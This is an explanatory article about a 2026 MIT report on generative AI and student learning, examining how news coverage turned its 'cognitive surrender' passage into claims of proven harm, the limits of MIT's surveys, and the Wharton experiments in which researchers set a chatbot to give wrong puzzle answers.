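# The 2026 MIT report on AI and student learning: "cognitive surrender" and the illusion of learning

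## The MIT report and the headline it produced

In August 2026 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a report on how generative AI is changing teaching and learning on its campus. A committee of professors, staff and students wrote it. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, computer code or images on request. A student can use it to explain a lecture or to write an entire assignment. In September newspapers in several countries repeated two phrases from one paragraph of the report, "cognitive surrender" and the "illusion of learning", and some presented them as the results of a scientific study.

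The New York Times ran its story on 15 September. Its four reporters, Mark Arsenault, Dana Goldstein, Alan Blinder and Sarah Mervosh, used the MIT report to introduce a story about American universities torn between promoting AI and restricting it. The Straits Times in Singapore reprinted it a day later as *An MIT report warns AI is causing ‘cognitive surrender’* (2026). The Star (2026) in Malaysia used the same headline, so the wording probably came with the story. HuffPost Greece followed on 19 September with *Έρευνα ΜΙΤ* (Κολυβά, 2026). Its headline translates as "MIT study: Artificial intelligence causes 'cognitive resignation' in students", and the second half is about why students have an "illusion of learning".

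The committee was not asked to run an experiment comparing what students learn with and without AI, and it did not run one, though anyone who read only that headline would think it had.

### Who wrote the report, and how

In January 2026 MIT's chancellor, provost and faculty chair asked the committee to assess how people at MIT already use AI, identify innovations in teaching and assessment, and propose a policy on AI use. Under the full charge, which MIT posted on its faculty governance site, assessing use meant documenting how instructors work with AI and finding out how students "judge the benefits and liabilities" of using it. The charge did not include testing whether students who use AI end up knowing less.

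The committee had eighteen members: twelve professors, the director of the libraries, the director of MIT's Teaching and Learning Lab, two doctoral students and two undergraduates. Eric Klopfer, a professor of comparative media studies, and Sam Madden, a computer scientist, co-chaired it. The committee met weekly through the spring, surveyed the campus about its use of AI and attitudes toward it, read other universities' policies and held listening sessions, some only for students. It disclosed that it had used ChatGPT to look for overlapping sections in early drafts, but said the report contained no AI-generated text.

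The finished report is dated 13 August 2026. MIT's president released it on 25 August with a letter to the campus, *AI and education* (Kornbluth, 2026), which described AI as "a kind of superpower, with both extraordinary potential and disturbing risks". The committee describes the report in its first line as "a call to action", and about half of the 38 pages are recommendations, chiefly for redesigning courses and protecting in-person learning.

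### The passage behind the headline

Both phrases come from section 2.7, where MIT's committee set out one of its eight guiding principles, "Augmentation not automation". The section opens with the prediction that as AI grows more capable, it will be possible, "and tempting", to hand it more of one's thinking. Students told the committee that they felt this temptation most when they feared missing a deadline.

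The committee then wrote of "early signals" that "overreliance on chatbots can have" four serious consequences: less critical thinking, weaker memory, less confidence and poorer mastery of the subject. The wording limits the claim. "Early signals" is much weaker than "findings", and "can" makes the harm a possibility. "Overreliance" implies that some reliance does no harm, although the committee did not try to determine how much is too much. The sentence also has no footnote, so readers cannot look up which signals the committee had in mind.

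The next sentence contains both phrases that made the news. "Getting the right answer from a chatbot can create the illusion of learning," the committee wrote. A student with a correct solution on the page may believe they could have produced it themselves, then find out in an exam without a chatbot that they can't. The committee described a second possible effect, writing that a right answer "can also trigger" cognitive surrender, "where students fall back on AI at the first hint of struggle".

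Here is the passage beside the two headlines:

| | MIT | The Straits Times | Κολυβά |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of document | report | report | study (*έρευνα*) |
| Verb | "can also trigger" | "is causing" | "causes" (*προκαλεί*) |
| Source of the harm | overreliance on chatbots | AI | AI |

The change from "report" to "study" is probably the most misleading, since "study" implies that somebody measured something. The Greek word *έρευνα* can also mean a survey, and the committee did run surveys. The article also opens with "in a new report". But most readers will take *έρευνα* to mean an experiment when it appears next to the verb "causes".

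English-language coverage was the first to turn "can" into a flat statement of cause. The change appears in the headline of the reprints and in the opening lines of the Times story, where the reporters wrote that, according to MIT, AI "is triggering" cognitive surrender. The AI-generated summary in The Straits Times states that AI causes cognitive surrender, while the automatic summary above Κολυβά's article mentions only a "possible" cognitive resignation, which is closer to the committee's wording than the article's own headline is.

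The shift from overreliance to AI in general is less clear-cut. The sentence about surrender refers to "getting the right answer from a chatbot", which covers plenty of ordinary use. But the paragraph is about overreliance, and the committee immediately went on to call for AI that would "expand what's possible for students to think about, learn, and solve".

A headline writer could have found firmer statements elsewhere in the report. In section 2.4, MIT's committee wrote that "many uses of AI deprive students of the opportunity to learn", and it later said it was "clear" that unthinking use of AI to complete assignments reduces what students learn. Neither statement is qualified with "can", but both are about some uses of AI rather than all of them, and the committee cited no research for either. Its members were evidently more convinced of the harm than section 2.7 alone suggests, but they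 had no more evidence for it.

### How the story changed from country to country

The first articles about the report had a different emphasis. In late August, according to MIT News, Susan Svrluga of the Washington Post wrote about "dramatic changes in campus culture" affecting study groups, office hours and undergraduate research. *MIT Warns That AI Can Now Credibly Complete Pretty Much Any Undergrad Assignment* (Landymore, 2026), published on 30 August, led with what the technology can do. The phrase "cognitive surrender" was in a headline by 13 September, two days before the Times story, on an item from the Indian broadcaster NDTV that CINA Radio also ran as *'Cognitive Surrender'* (2026).

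After that the translations diverged. The Greek *παραίτηση* is the everyday word for quitting a job. The French site Developpez.com chose "abandon" in *Les élèves risquent l'abandon cognitif en s'appuyant sur l'IA*. Both it and HuffPost Greece called the report a study, but the French headline kept two qualifications that the Greek one dropped, that students "risk" cognitive abandonment and that the cause is overuse. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, called the document a report in *MIT raporuna göre yapay zeka öğrencilerin öğrenme deneyimini sekteye uğratıyor*, then wrote that it had "revealed" that AI tools disrupt learning.

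The Chinese version differs most from the report. In its headline, 凤凰网's *麻省理工学院新发现* (2026) announces a "new discovery" at MIT that AI is causing a "decline in cognitive ability". This describes damage to the mind, whereas cognitive surrender is a behavior that a person can stop. The article also credits MIT's researchers with coining the term, which they had borrowed. It cites a 2025 MIT experiment on essay writing and treats the experiment and the report as studies that confirm each other.

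Some of this confusion probably comes from the Times story, which placed measurements next to the committee's opinions. A Korean summary of the story, *AI 쓰다 스스로 생각 안 해"⋯MIT, '인지적 항복' 경고* (정, 2026), mentions a study of about 26,000 Chinese secondary-school pupils and an experiment with people who wrote with a chatbot's help. The committee conducted neither, but a hurried reader could easily credit MIT with both. The Korean reporter was otherwise careful, writing that students "can" fall into an illusion of learning and that MIT does not want AI blocked.

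Some outlets did not present the report as a discovery of harm. On the same day as the Greek article, Michelle (2026) reported on the proposed reforms for Black Enterprise in *MIT Calls For Higher Ed Redesign As AI Reshapes Learning*. In Boston, Carapezza (2026) asked in *‘Cognitive surrender’* whether college students who use AI are really learning.

### The benefits, and the one experimental paper

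The Greek headline also omits the good deal of promise that MIT's committee saw in AI for learning. The committee listed timely help, individual feedback, better accessibility and support for students who would otherwise be stuck. It wrote that software engineering students can now build something close to a professional product in one term. One instructor who trains mediators reported that students practised more with an AI coach, because they no longer had to do it awkwardly in front of others, and that their skills improved. But the committee said these benefits become drawbacks if students use AI to avoid working with other people.

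This favourable evidence is no stronger than the unfavourable evidence. The mediation example is one instructor's account, with no comparison group, and much of what the committee wrote about isolation and lost confidence is also based on what people told it.

The committee did cite one piece of experimental research on thinking, in a footnote to the words "cognitive surrender". The 2026 paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, is by Shaw and Nave, two researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, Wharton. They introduced the term to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. The committee used it slightly differently. Its phrase, falling back on AI "at the first hint of struggle", describes when a student turns to the chatbot, while Shaw and Nave's definition is about how the student treats the answer. A student who consults a chatbot immediately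 and then checks every line of its reply would fit the committee's description but not theirs.

The Wharton experiments also did not measure learning, which matters more for the headline. Shaw and Nave gave people short reasoning puzzles and a chatbot they could consult, made the chatbot give wrong answers some of the time, and recorded people's answers. They did not teach participants anything or later test what anyone remembered. They described their data as a "snapshot" and wrote that their theory is "not a warning about AI's dangers". The paper is good evidence of how readily people accept an AI's answer, but we need to look to other research for evidence on whether a student who accepts such answers for a semester knows less at the end of it.

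### Terms for reading the research

Most of that research depends on distinguishing *assisted performance*, which is how well a person does a task while AI is available, from performance on an *unaided test*, which is taken without AI and shows what the person has learned. Suppose a student scores 9 out of 10 on a problem set with a chatbot open and 5 out of 10 on similar problems in an exam hall. The 9 reflects the chatbot's work as well as the student's, so a student who takes it as proof of having learned the material is under the illusion of learning. AI can raise assisted scores while lowering unaided ones, or raise both. MIT's committee thought that AI could already produce credible answers to almost any written undergraduate assignment, in which case a homework mark is no longer good evidence of what a student can do.

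*Cognitive offloading* means handing a limited task to a tool while still directing the reasoning oneself. Shaw and Nave gave the calculator as their example and contrasted offloading with surrender, in which the person hands over the judgment too. A physics student who sets up an equation and lets a calculator do the arithmetic is offloading, but one who pastes the whole problem into a chatbot and copies out the reply unread is surrendering. Offloading can still harm learning when the task handed over is what the course is meant to teach. Using a calculator does little harm to the physics student's learning, but it would keep a child who is learning to multiply from getting the practice they need.

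*Productive struggle* is working through a difficulty in a way that produces lasting understanding. MIT's committee considered it necessary for "actual learning" and argued that students who automate their assignments deprive themselves of it. Productive struggles are hard to identify in advance. A student may learn a great deal from an hour spent finding the flaw in their own proof, but nothing from an hour lost to a misprint in the question. The committee counted help for students who are stuck among AI's benefits, so it did not consider every struggle worthwhile. The effect of that help on learning depends on whether it arrives before or after the student has done the useful part of the work, which is hard to measure with a survey.

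Researchers often report results in *standard deviations* (SD), which measure how widely scores spread around their average and allow comparison between tests with different scales. If four pupils score 60, 60, 80 and 80, their average is 70, every score is 10 points away from it, and the standard deviation is 10. (When the distances vary, the standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance.) If a similar class that used AI averages 68 on the same test, it is 2 points behind, or 0.2 SD. On a test with a standard deviation of 100 points, a gap of 0.2 SD would be 20 points. When scores follow the usual bell curve, a fall of 0.2 SD takes a pupil from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile, where 42 of every 100 pupils score lower instead of 50.

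## What MIT found out about its own students

MIT's committee learned about students mostly by asking people. It held listening sessions, met with the offices that handle discipline, campus computing and online courses, and used three surveys: one it wrote itself, a general survey of life at MIT to which it added questions about AI, and one from the student newspaper.

### How students use AI and how they feel about it

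The student newspaper, The Tech (2025), ran its anonymous survey from 4 to 18 November 2025, with help from the university's Institutional Research office. MIT counted 1,002 respondents, 659 of them undergraduates. The questions were about large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Of the 592 undergraduates who said how often they used these models, 46% used them daily and about 30% a few times a week. 90% of undergraduates were somewhat or very concerned about overreliance, and 67% were very concerned.

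Some of them were probably thinking of other people. One lab assistant told The Tech about students who let AI complete a line of code incorrectly, then came to ask why it didn't work. Another respondent was worried about their own habits, and put only "very specific questions" about lectures to ChatGPT so that their research skills would not fall into disuse. So the 90% is not the share of undergraduates who think that they themselves rely on AI too much. (Nor does being worried guarantee that a student can tell how much they have learned.)

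MIT's committee listed "coursework completion" among the common uses of AI, at over 50% of undergraduates, but most of these students seem to consult AI about their homework rather than have it produce the answers. When The Tech asked what students did with AI output for coursework, fewer than 20% said they used any of it, either nearly unchanged or as a draft that they revised heavily. More than 40% said they used AI for inspiration or to check that their work was complete. The survey was anonymous, but some students may still have kept quiet about forbidden uses.

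The general survey, the Quality of Life survey, goes to everyone at MIT every two years, and about 8,200 people on the main campus answered it in spring 2026. Among undergraduates, 40% said AI made them feel more replaceable and 34% said more capable. But for the campus as a whole, MIT's committee reported that 27% felt more replaceable and 40% more capable. Only 23% of all respondents were optimistic about generative AI, although 60% said it made them more efficient.

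The committee's own survey, also from spring 2026, drew 1,632 responses from students, faculty and other teaching staff. Among students, 46% said they used ChatGPT "often" or "very often". (The newspaper's figure, also 46%, was for daily use of any language model.) Respondents broadly agreed that AI made them more productive and that they were becoming more dependent on it, but they were divided on whether it helps learning. This opinion question was the closest the committee came to the subject of the headlines.

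The same survey asked what concerned people about AI, and many chose hallucinations, false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. Another 163 people wrote in a concern under "Other", and 79 of those concerns were about learning and cognitive development. MIT's committee concluded that such questions "dominated" the responses. They made up nearly half of the written ones, but 79 people are about 5% of everyone who took the survey, and some of them may have been instructors. However, harm to learning wasn't on the survey's list of concerns, and many more people might have ticked it if it had been.

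### What a 12% response rate allows

The committee's survey got 1,632 responses, a rate of 12%, so roughly 12,000 people received it and did not answer. The respondents selected themselves, and the usual margin of error does not account for that. It would be about 2.5 points if the committee had picked 1,632 people at random and all of them had replied.

A made-up example shows how large the problem could be. Suppose 300 of 1,000 students use ChatGPT often, and 20% of them answer a survey about AI, but only 10% of the other students do. The survey would then include 60 frequent users and 70 others, putting frequent use at 46% when the true figure is 30%. If frequent users were instead half as likely as other students to answer, a survey result of 46% would mean the true figure was 63%.

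It is not known which way the actual survey was biased. MIT's provost, chancellor and faculty chair had told the campus about it in a March letter devoted to AI, *An important AI update* (Chandrakasan, Nobles and Levy, 2026), and people with no strong feelings about AI had little reason to take part. MIT's committee described the response rate as "fairly uniform" across schools, but it ranged from 10% in the business school to 20% in humanities, arts and social sciences. The business school also reported by far the heaviest use of AI. Unless the committee corrected for that school's low response rate, its totals slightly understate how much the campus uses AI.

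A low response rate is normal for this kind of survey. In 2022, 13% of the MIT students who received a national health questionnaire completed it. At the University of Michigan, volunteer instructors gave an AI survey to their own classes and collected 1,611 responses. *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey* states that this was not a formally representative sample. MIT's committee published its response rate but did not include such a warning with its results.

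The Quality of Life survey is probably the most representative of the three. In 2024, 43% of those surveyed responded, including 38% of undergraduates, according to The Tech's *MIT administration releases results from 2024 Quality of Life survey* (2024). In 2026, MIT's president emailed everyone a personal link. Engineering departments also competed for the highest response rate, and the chemical engineers planned a party if they won, according to MIT's *Make your voice heard!* (2026). More importantly, the survey covered life at MIT in general, so people had reasons to answer it that were unrelated to AI. Even so, only slightly more undergraduates felt replaceable (40%) than capable (34%), so the students who didn't answer could have reversed the result.

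The newspaper's survey reached 14.5% of undergraduates, and their majors roughly matched those of the student body, but students worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. That bias is unlikely to explain the survey's largest result, the share of students who were at least somewhat concerned. If worried students had been twice as likely to respond as the rest, the true share would still be about 82%. Under the same assumption, the share who were very concerned would fall from 67% to about half. It seems safe to believe that most MIT undergraduates use AI regularly and that most are uneasy about relying on it, but the percentages may not be accurate to the nearest ten points.

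The survey could not have shown whether students were learning less, even if every student had responded. A student who asks for a hint after an hour's work and one who copies every answer can both report "daily use", and only tests taken without AI could show the difference in what they learned.

### Office hours, online discussion and study groups

MIT's committee wrote that in less than three years AI had "driven major shifts in campus culture". It named lower attendance at office hours (set times when instructors and teaching assistants help students), less participation in online discussions and, "as we heard anecdotally", fewer study groups meeting in person.

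The committee applied the word "anecdotally" only to the study groups. It gave no figures or source for the other two changes, though both are easy to count. Elsewhere it dropped the qualifier and wrote that reliance on chatbots "displaces peer-to-peer connections like study groups". Higher Ed Dive, a trade news site, told readers that the evidence on study groups was anecdotal. The Next Web's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* described all three changes as "measurable shifts", although the committee published no measurements.

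At least one large MIT course doesn't fit the description. In The Tech's *Turning to the text box*, the Physics I instructors Michelle Tomasik and Krishna Rajagopal said they still offered 23 hours of office hours a week, and that these tended to be "full of students". Yet students in the course told the newspaper they also used chatbots for help. One said that asking for help in a crowded room could feel like "hogging" the teaching assistant, whereas they could ask a chatbot any number of "dumb questions". Another started problem sets at the weekend, before many classmates had, and asked Google's Gemini about as often as they asked other students. In a course with hundreds of students, many could use a chatbot instead of going to office hours without a visible drop in attendance.

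Other universities show some signs of the same shift. A professor at the University of Southern California told the Daily Trojan (2026) that it was harder to get to know students when only one or two came to office hours, and blamed ChatGPT. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 326 Harvard undergraduates. For about a quarter of those who used AI, it had begun to replace office hours and required reading. In *The Evolving Usage of GenAI by Computing Students* (2024), the share of students who had never asked ChatGPT for help fell from 34% in 2023 to 6% in 2024, although each year's sample had fewer than 50 students.

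So it is plausible that AI has drawn some MIT students away from office hours, but harder to say how much of any decline it caused. The academics in Times Higher Education's *Death of office hours ‘damaging student-tutor relationships’* also blamed larger classes and students' part-time jobs. *Why students have stopped coming to class*, an essay from HERDSA, an Australasian society for research on higher education, attributes falling lecture attendance to the pandemic, which its author thinks destroyed many young people's belief that sustained effort pays off. MIT's committee also wrote that in-person communities had not fully recovered from the pandemic. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, during that recovery, so even a careful count of students at office hours before and after its release would mix the two effects. It would be more informative to compare courses where students use AI a lot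 with similar courses where they use it little.

### Isolation, confidence and the "social contract"

The committee's broadest claims are in a list near the front of its report of "signs" that AI is "increasing isolation", "undermining student mastery and confidence" and eroding the "social contract" between instructors and students, among other effects. The committee used "social contract" to mean a shared understanding of what education is for and what students, instructors and the university owe one another.

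The evidence is best for the social contract, which is largely a matter of how people regard each other, because people can report that directly. In the listening sessions, instructors said that having to police AI use was damaging their relationships with students. Students feared false accusations, and they saw a double standard when instructors who restricted AI used it themselves for slides, feedback or grading. MIT's committee said a "common refrain" among students was to ask why they should come to class if the teacher was going to give an AI-generated lecture. Some instructors were considering replacing undergraduate research assistants with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

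It is much less clear how widespread this mistrust is. The committee did not report how many listening sessions it held or how many people came. aiEDU's *K-12 AI Research Atlas*, a catalog of research on AI in schools, notes that qualitative work like this can explain why people hold a view but "can never tell you how common" it is. The newspaper's survey provides limited evidence. About two-thirds of respondents had unfavorable views of AI teaching assistants, and over three-quarters opposed oral exams conducted by a language model. But the questions were about tools MIT might adopt, and a student can dislike the idea of an AI examiner and still trust their professors.

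The closest survey result to lost confidence is that 40% of undergraduates felt more replaceable. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from "replaceable" to "capable", so anyone who felt both had to choose one side or the middle. Feeling replaceable is also probably more about jobs than coursework, since a student may be confident in their programming and still expect a company to prefer a cheaper machine.

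The claim about isolation has the least supporting evidence. MIT's committee published no survey results on loneliness or on how much time students spend together. The national report it cited on students' mental health covers American higher education in general. When the committee returned to the subject later, it wrote more cautiously that "anecdotally" AI "may already be" affecting students' well-being. It also recommended that MIT "begin tracking" campus engagement, which suggests it knew the figures were missing. Anadolu Ajansı nevertheless reported, as if the committee had established it, that students who had given up studying together were becoming increasingly isolated.

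### Are the rules confusing?

The committee's conclusion about instructors' guidance on AI seems to conflict with two survey results it printed in an appendix. The committee wrote that students find this guidance "often confusing and unclear", and listed students' confusion among its main insights. But in the Quality of Life survey, 72% of undergraduates agreed that MIT had given them adequate guidance about AI. In the newspaper's survey, about 75% said their professors were clear about what they expected. The committee did not discuss the conflict.

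Part of the explanation may be that the rules are clear within each course but differ between courses. The Tech's *Course 6 and 18 faculty members share mixed perspectives on AI* (2025) gives examples. An introductory Python course advertised an AI tutor and let students use AI to understand concepts, but not to generate code. A course on machine learning in biology allowed ChatGPT on problem sets if students included a link to the conversation. Theoretical courses tended to ban AI altogether. A student could know the rule in every course and still not understand why one course allowed a use of AI that another treated as cheating. Neither survey result shows whether students understood the reasons for the rules, and the committee reported complaints that the rules lacked justification.

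The complaints may also have come from other people, such as graduate students. In the Quality of Life survey, groups other than undergraduates were much less likely to say that they had received adequate guidance. Even if three-quarters of undergraduates are satisfied, the remaining quarter is over a thousand students. The committee was right that the rules vary, and they continued to vary after it reported. On the day MIT released the report, the faculty chair wrote in *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026) that there would again be no Institute-wide rules for the fall.

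## The Wharton experiments that defined cognitive surrender

In the January 2026 paper that MIT's committee cited, Shaw and Nave reported three experiments with 1,372 people, who each worked through seven short puzzles. They analyzed 9,593 attempts. MIT's surveys had recorded what students said about AI, but Shaw and Nave wanted to learn how people treat a chatbot's answers, so they chose which answers would be wrong.

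### AI as a third system

Psychologists often divide thinking into two kinds, which Daniel Kahneman made famous in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is fast and automatic, and people use it to answer "two plus two". System 2 is slow and takes effort, and most people need it to work out 1,347 times 12. Nave gave both examples on an April call with a news service, published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026). Nave said that people prefer to avoid System 2 and tend to use it only when the reward is large enough or their first answer looks doubtful.

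Shaw and Nave added a System 3, reasoning done outside the brain by software, and called the result Tri-System Theory. Its main prediction is that having AI within reach changes how people use the other two systems. A chatbot's answer looks like the product of careful analysis but takes almost no effort to get. Someone who doubts their first guess can ask the chatbot instead of working the problem out, and someone who asks immediately may never make a guess.

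A simpler description would be that AI is a very convenient adviser. People have always taken advice, and two-system theories have critics, as Shaw and Nave acknowledged. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw answered that a human expert knows one field and is not always available, while AI covers every field at any hour and shows little doubt. These seem like differences of degree. The results are of interest either way, but the experiments can't settle the question because no participant got the same answers from a human.

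### What counts as surrender

Shaw and Nave described cognitive surrender more fully as a tendency to defer "judgment, effort, and responsibility" to an AI's output. They distinguished it from two older ideas, and driving provides an example of each:

- **Cognitive offloading:** a driver lets a satnav plan the route, but watches the road and ignores an instruction to turn into a closed street.
- **Automation bias:** a driver follows the satnav into a lake. The term covers specific errors that people make with automated aids, either by acting on a bad instruction or by missing a problem that the aid did not flag.

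Surrender is broader than automation bias and does not require an error. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to move to another city, and goes because it said yes, has surrendered the decision even if the move turns out well. The boundary is not sharp, though, since Nave compared surrender to the car in the lake on the April call. Nave also described surrender as adopting the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". That description would exclude a student who knowingly copies a chatbot's solution, but the paper's definition includes that student.

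MIT's committee used "cognitive surrender" to mean turning to AI at the first difficulty, which is a claim about persistence. Shaw and Nave mainly measured whether people opened the chatbot, whether they kept its answer and whether they ended up correct. To test the committee's claim, researchers would need to measure how soon people give up, as some did in experiments that gave people an AI assistant and then removed it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) stretched the term in a different way, inferring surrender from a pattern in the results of pupils on a maths platform.

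### The puzzles and the hidden instructions

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists designed to identify people who go with their first thought. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? The right answer is 5 cents, with the bat at $1.05. Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The arithmetic is easy, so a wrong answer usually means the person did not check. Shaw and Nave used reworded versions because many people have seen the original questions.

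Some participants had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each puzzle. They could ignore it, ask it about the puzzle or talk to it about something else. When they asked about the puzzle, instructions hidden from them made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. They could then enter any answer they chose.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, 238 with access to a chatbot and 121 without. Those with access opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was correct and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

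People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Shaw and Nave summarized this as a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 15, though the exact loss is 14.3. These scores include puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, so the effect on those who consulted it was larger.

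The 79.8% overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because its wrong answers were the tempting ones that many people would have given anyway. On the April call, Shaw said people taking this test generally give either the correct answer or the tempting one, and more than half of the answers from the group without a chatbot were wrong. A participant who already thought "10 cents" and then got the same answer from the chatbot would count as having surrendered, even though the chatbot only confirmed their mistake. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, because it leaves out the mistakes people would have made on their own.

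The same problem affects a figure that Shaw and Nave calculated from all three experiments. Among cases where someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they classified 73.2% as surrender because the person followed the chatbot, and 19.7% as offloading because the person rejected its answer and got the puzzle right. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. But surrender is defined by a lack of scrutiny, and the experiments did not measure whether people scrutinized the chatbot's answers. The 73.2% would also include anyone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

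Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their confidence at 77.0 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. Part of the increase was justified, because the chatbot was right about half the time and people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, roughly 5 points more than the other group. If we read the confidence scale as the percentage of puzzles people thought they had solved, those without the chatbot overestimated themselves by about 20 points and those with it by about 26.

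### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot on every puzzle except one. About half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Shaw and Nave expected the time limit to make people rely on AI more, but people with the limit opened the chatbot slightly less often, on 49.9% of puzzles compared with 53.9% for those without it. The limit did make people worse at the puzzles, with accuracy on the one without a chatbot falling from 46.9% to 32.6%.

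With no time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 80.0% of puzzles when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. With the time limit, they solved 71.3% and 12.1%. Even with the limit, people with a correct chatbot did far better than people with no chatbot and no limit, which may help explain why MIT students felt most tempted to use AI when they feared missing a deadline.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether rewards and feedback could reduce surrender. Some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they found out immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither rewards nor feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling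 its right answers from its wrong ones, not just more suspicious of AI.

The participants who got money and feedback still followed the chatbot most of the times it was wrong. Because the same people got both, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

Participants in this experiment also rated their confidence on each puzzle, and they were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Still, each extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer.

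### Who surrendered most

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In the first experiment, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust went with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. People who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong answers. When Shaw and Nave combined the three experiments, they found the same for people who said they enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition".

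Trust was the more consistent predictor of whether people followed the chatbot. In the second experiment, neither reasoning scores nor enjoyment of thinking significantly predicted this once people had opened it. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot and thought it had helped.

In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants (35%) opened the chatbot once or never. They scored about as well as people without a chatbot. Their reasoning scores were about the same as those of people who used it more, but they trusted AI less and enjoyed thinking slightly more.

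### Is it irrational to trust a chatbot that is usually right?

An obvious objection to the word "surrender" is that relying on a good source is sensible. Nobody re-derives a bus timetable. We can test the objection with Shaw and Nave's own numbers. Suppose the chatbot is right with probability *p*. Having access to it gains 25 points when it is right and loses 15 when it is wrong, so people break even when

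25*p* = 15(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 15/40, or 37.5%. On those averages, people are better off with the chatbot as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time. At 50%, roughly the rate in the experiment, the average gain is 5 points. At 90% it would be 21 points, if people continued to respond in the same way. A chatbot that nobody had secretly told to fail would probably do much better than 37.5% on puzzles like these.

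The break-even point is not a constant of nature, though. For someone who always copies the chatbot, it equals their own unaided accuracy, since copying helps only if the chatbot is right more often than they are. A student who would get 90% alone loses by copying a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, while a student who would get 40% gains. The break-even points calculated from the exact scores show a similar pattern:

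| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

When people had a reason to try and could learn from their mistakes, they did no better with a chatbot that was right about half the time (63.3% of puzzles solved) than they did alone (64.2%). The 53% is a rough estimate, because each person in the third experiment answered only one puzzle without a chatbot. Counting only the uncertainty in that score, the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%.

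The calculation also treats every mistake as equally harmful. If losing a correct answer to bad advice did five times as much harm as gaining one did good, the chatbot would need to be right 75% of the time.

Shaw and Nave accept much of the objection. They wrote that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice in some fields. Nave told The Capitol Forum that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". But they reply that people often don't know when the AI is right, and may not notice that they have handed over the decision. Shaw described how a programmer who finds that AI writes good code could gradually come to trust it in general, then rely on it for mental health advice, where it may be much less accurate.

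The reply is plausible, but the experiments only partly support it. They show that people accept wrong answers they could have checked in a few seconds, but not that trust spreads from one subject to another, because everyone solved the same kind of puzzle. In the first experiment, participants had good reason to think that an ordinary chatbot could do simple arithmetic, and Shaw and Nave did not describe any payment for correct answers, so not checking was reasonable. The third experiment is harder to explain this way, because people still accepted most of the wrong answers when they could earn money for correct ones.

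In Wharton Executive Education's article, Nave set a higher standard for AI: a good system should help people when it is right and leave them no worse off when it is wrong. No doctor or textbook meets that standard, so it is more useful as a goal for designers than as a test of whether people are being irrational.

### Later experiments on wrong advice

Two other teams published experiments in 2026 that bear on this argument. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tried to rule out sensible reliance on the AI by asking questions it almost always got wrong. Over five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, an option that Shaw and Nave did not measure.

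In the first of these experiments, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. Without rewards for accuracy, access to AI cut correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have abandoned answers they would have got right. In the experiment that also measured confidence, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

Financial incentives helped a little. In one experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues offered 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and reminded people of this before every question. With these incentives, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%, while people without AI declined 41% of the time. At the average scores, someone who answered all six questions would lose about 3 cents without AI and about 36 cents with it.

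Marcoccia and colleagues argued that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was not reliable. But whether following advice is sensible depends on what people know about the source at the time, and the participants presumably did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong. The experiments do show that participants did not work this out for themselves, even on questions where some of them knew the answer. The researchers noted that they had not tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

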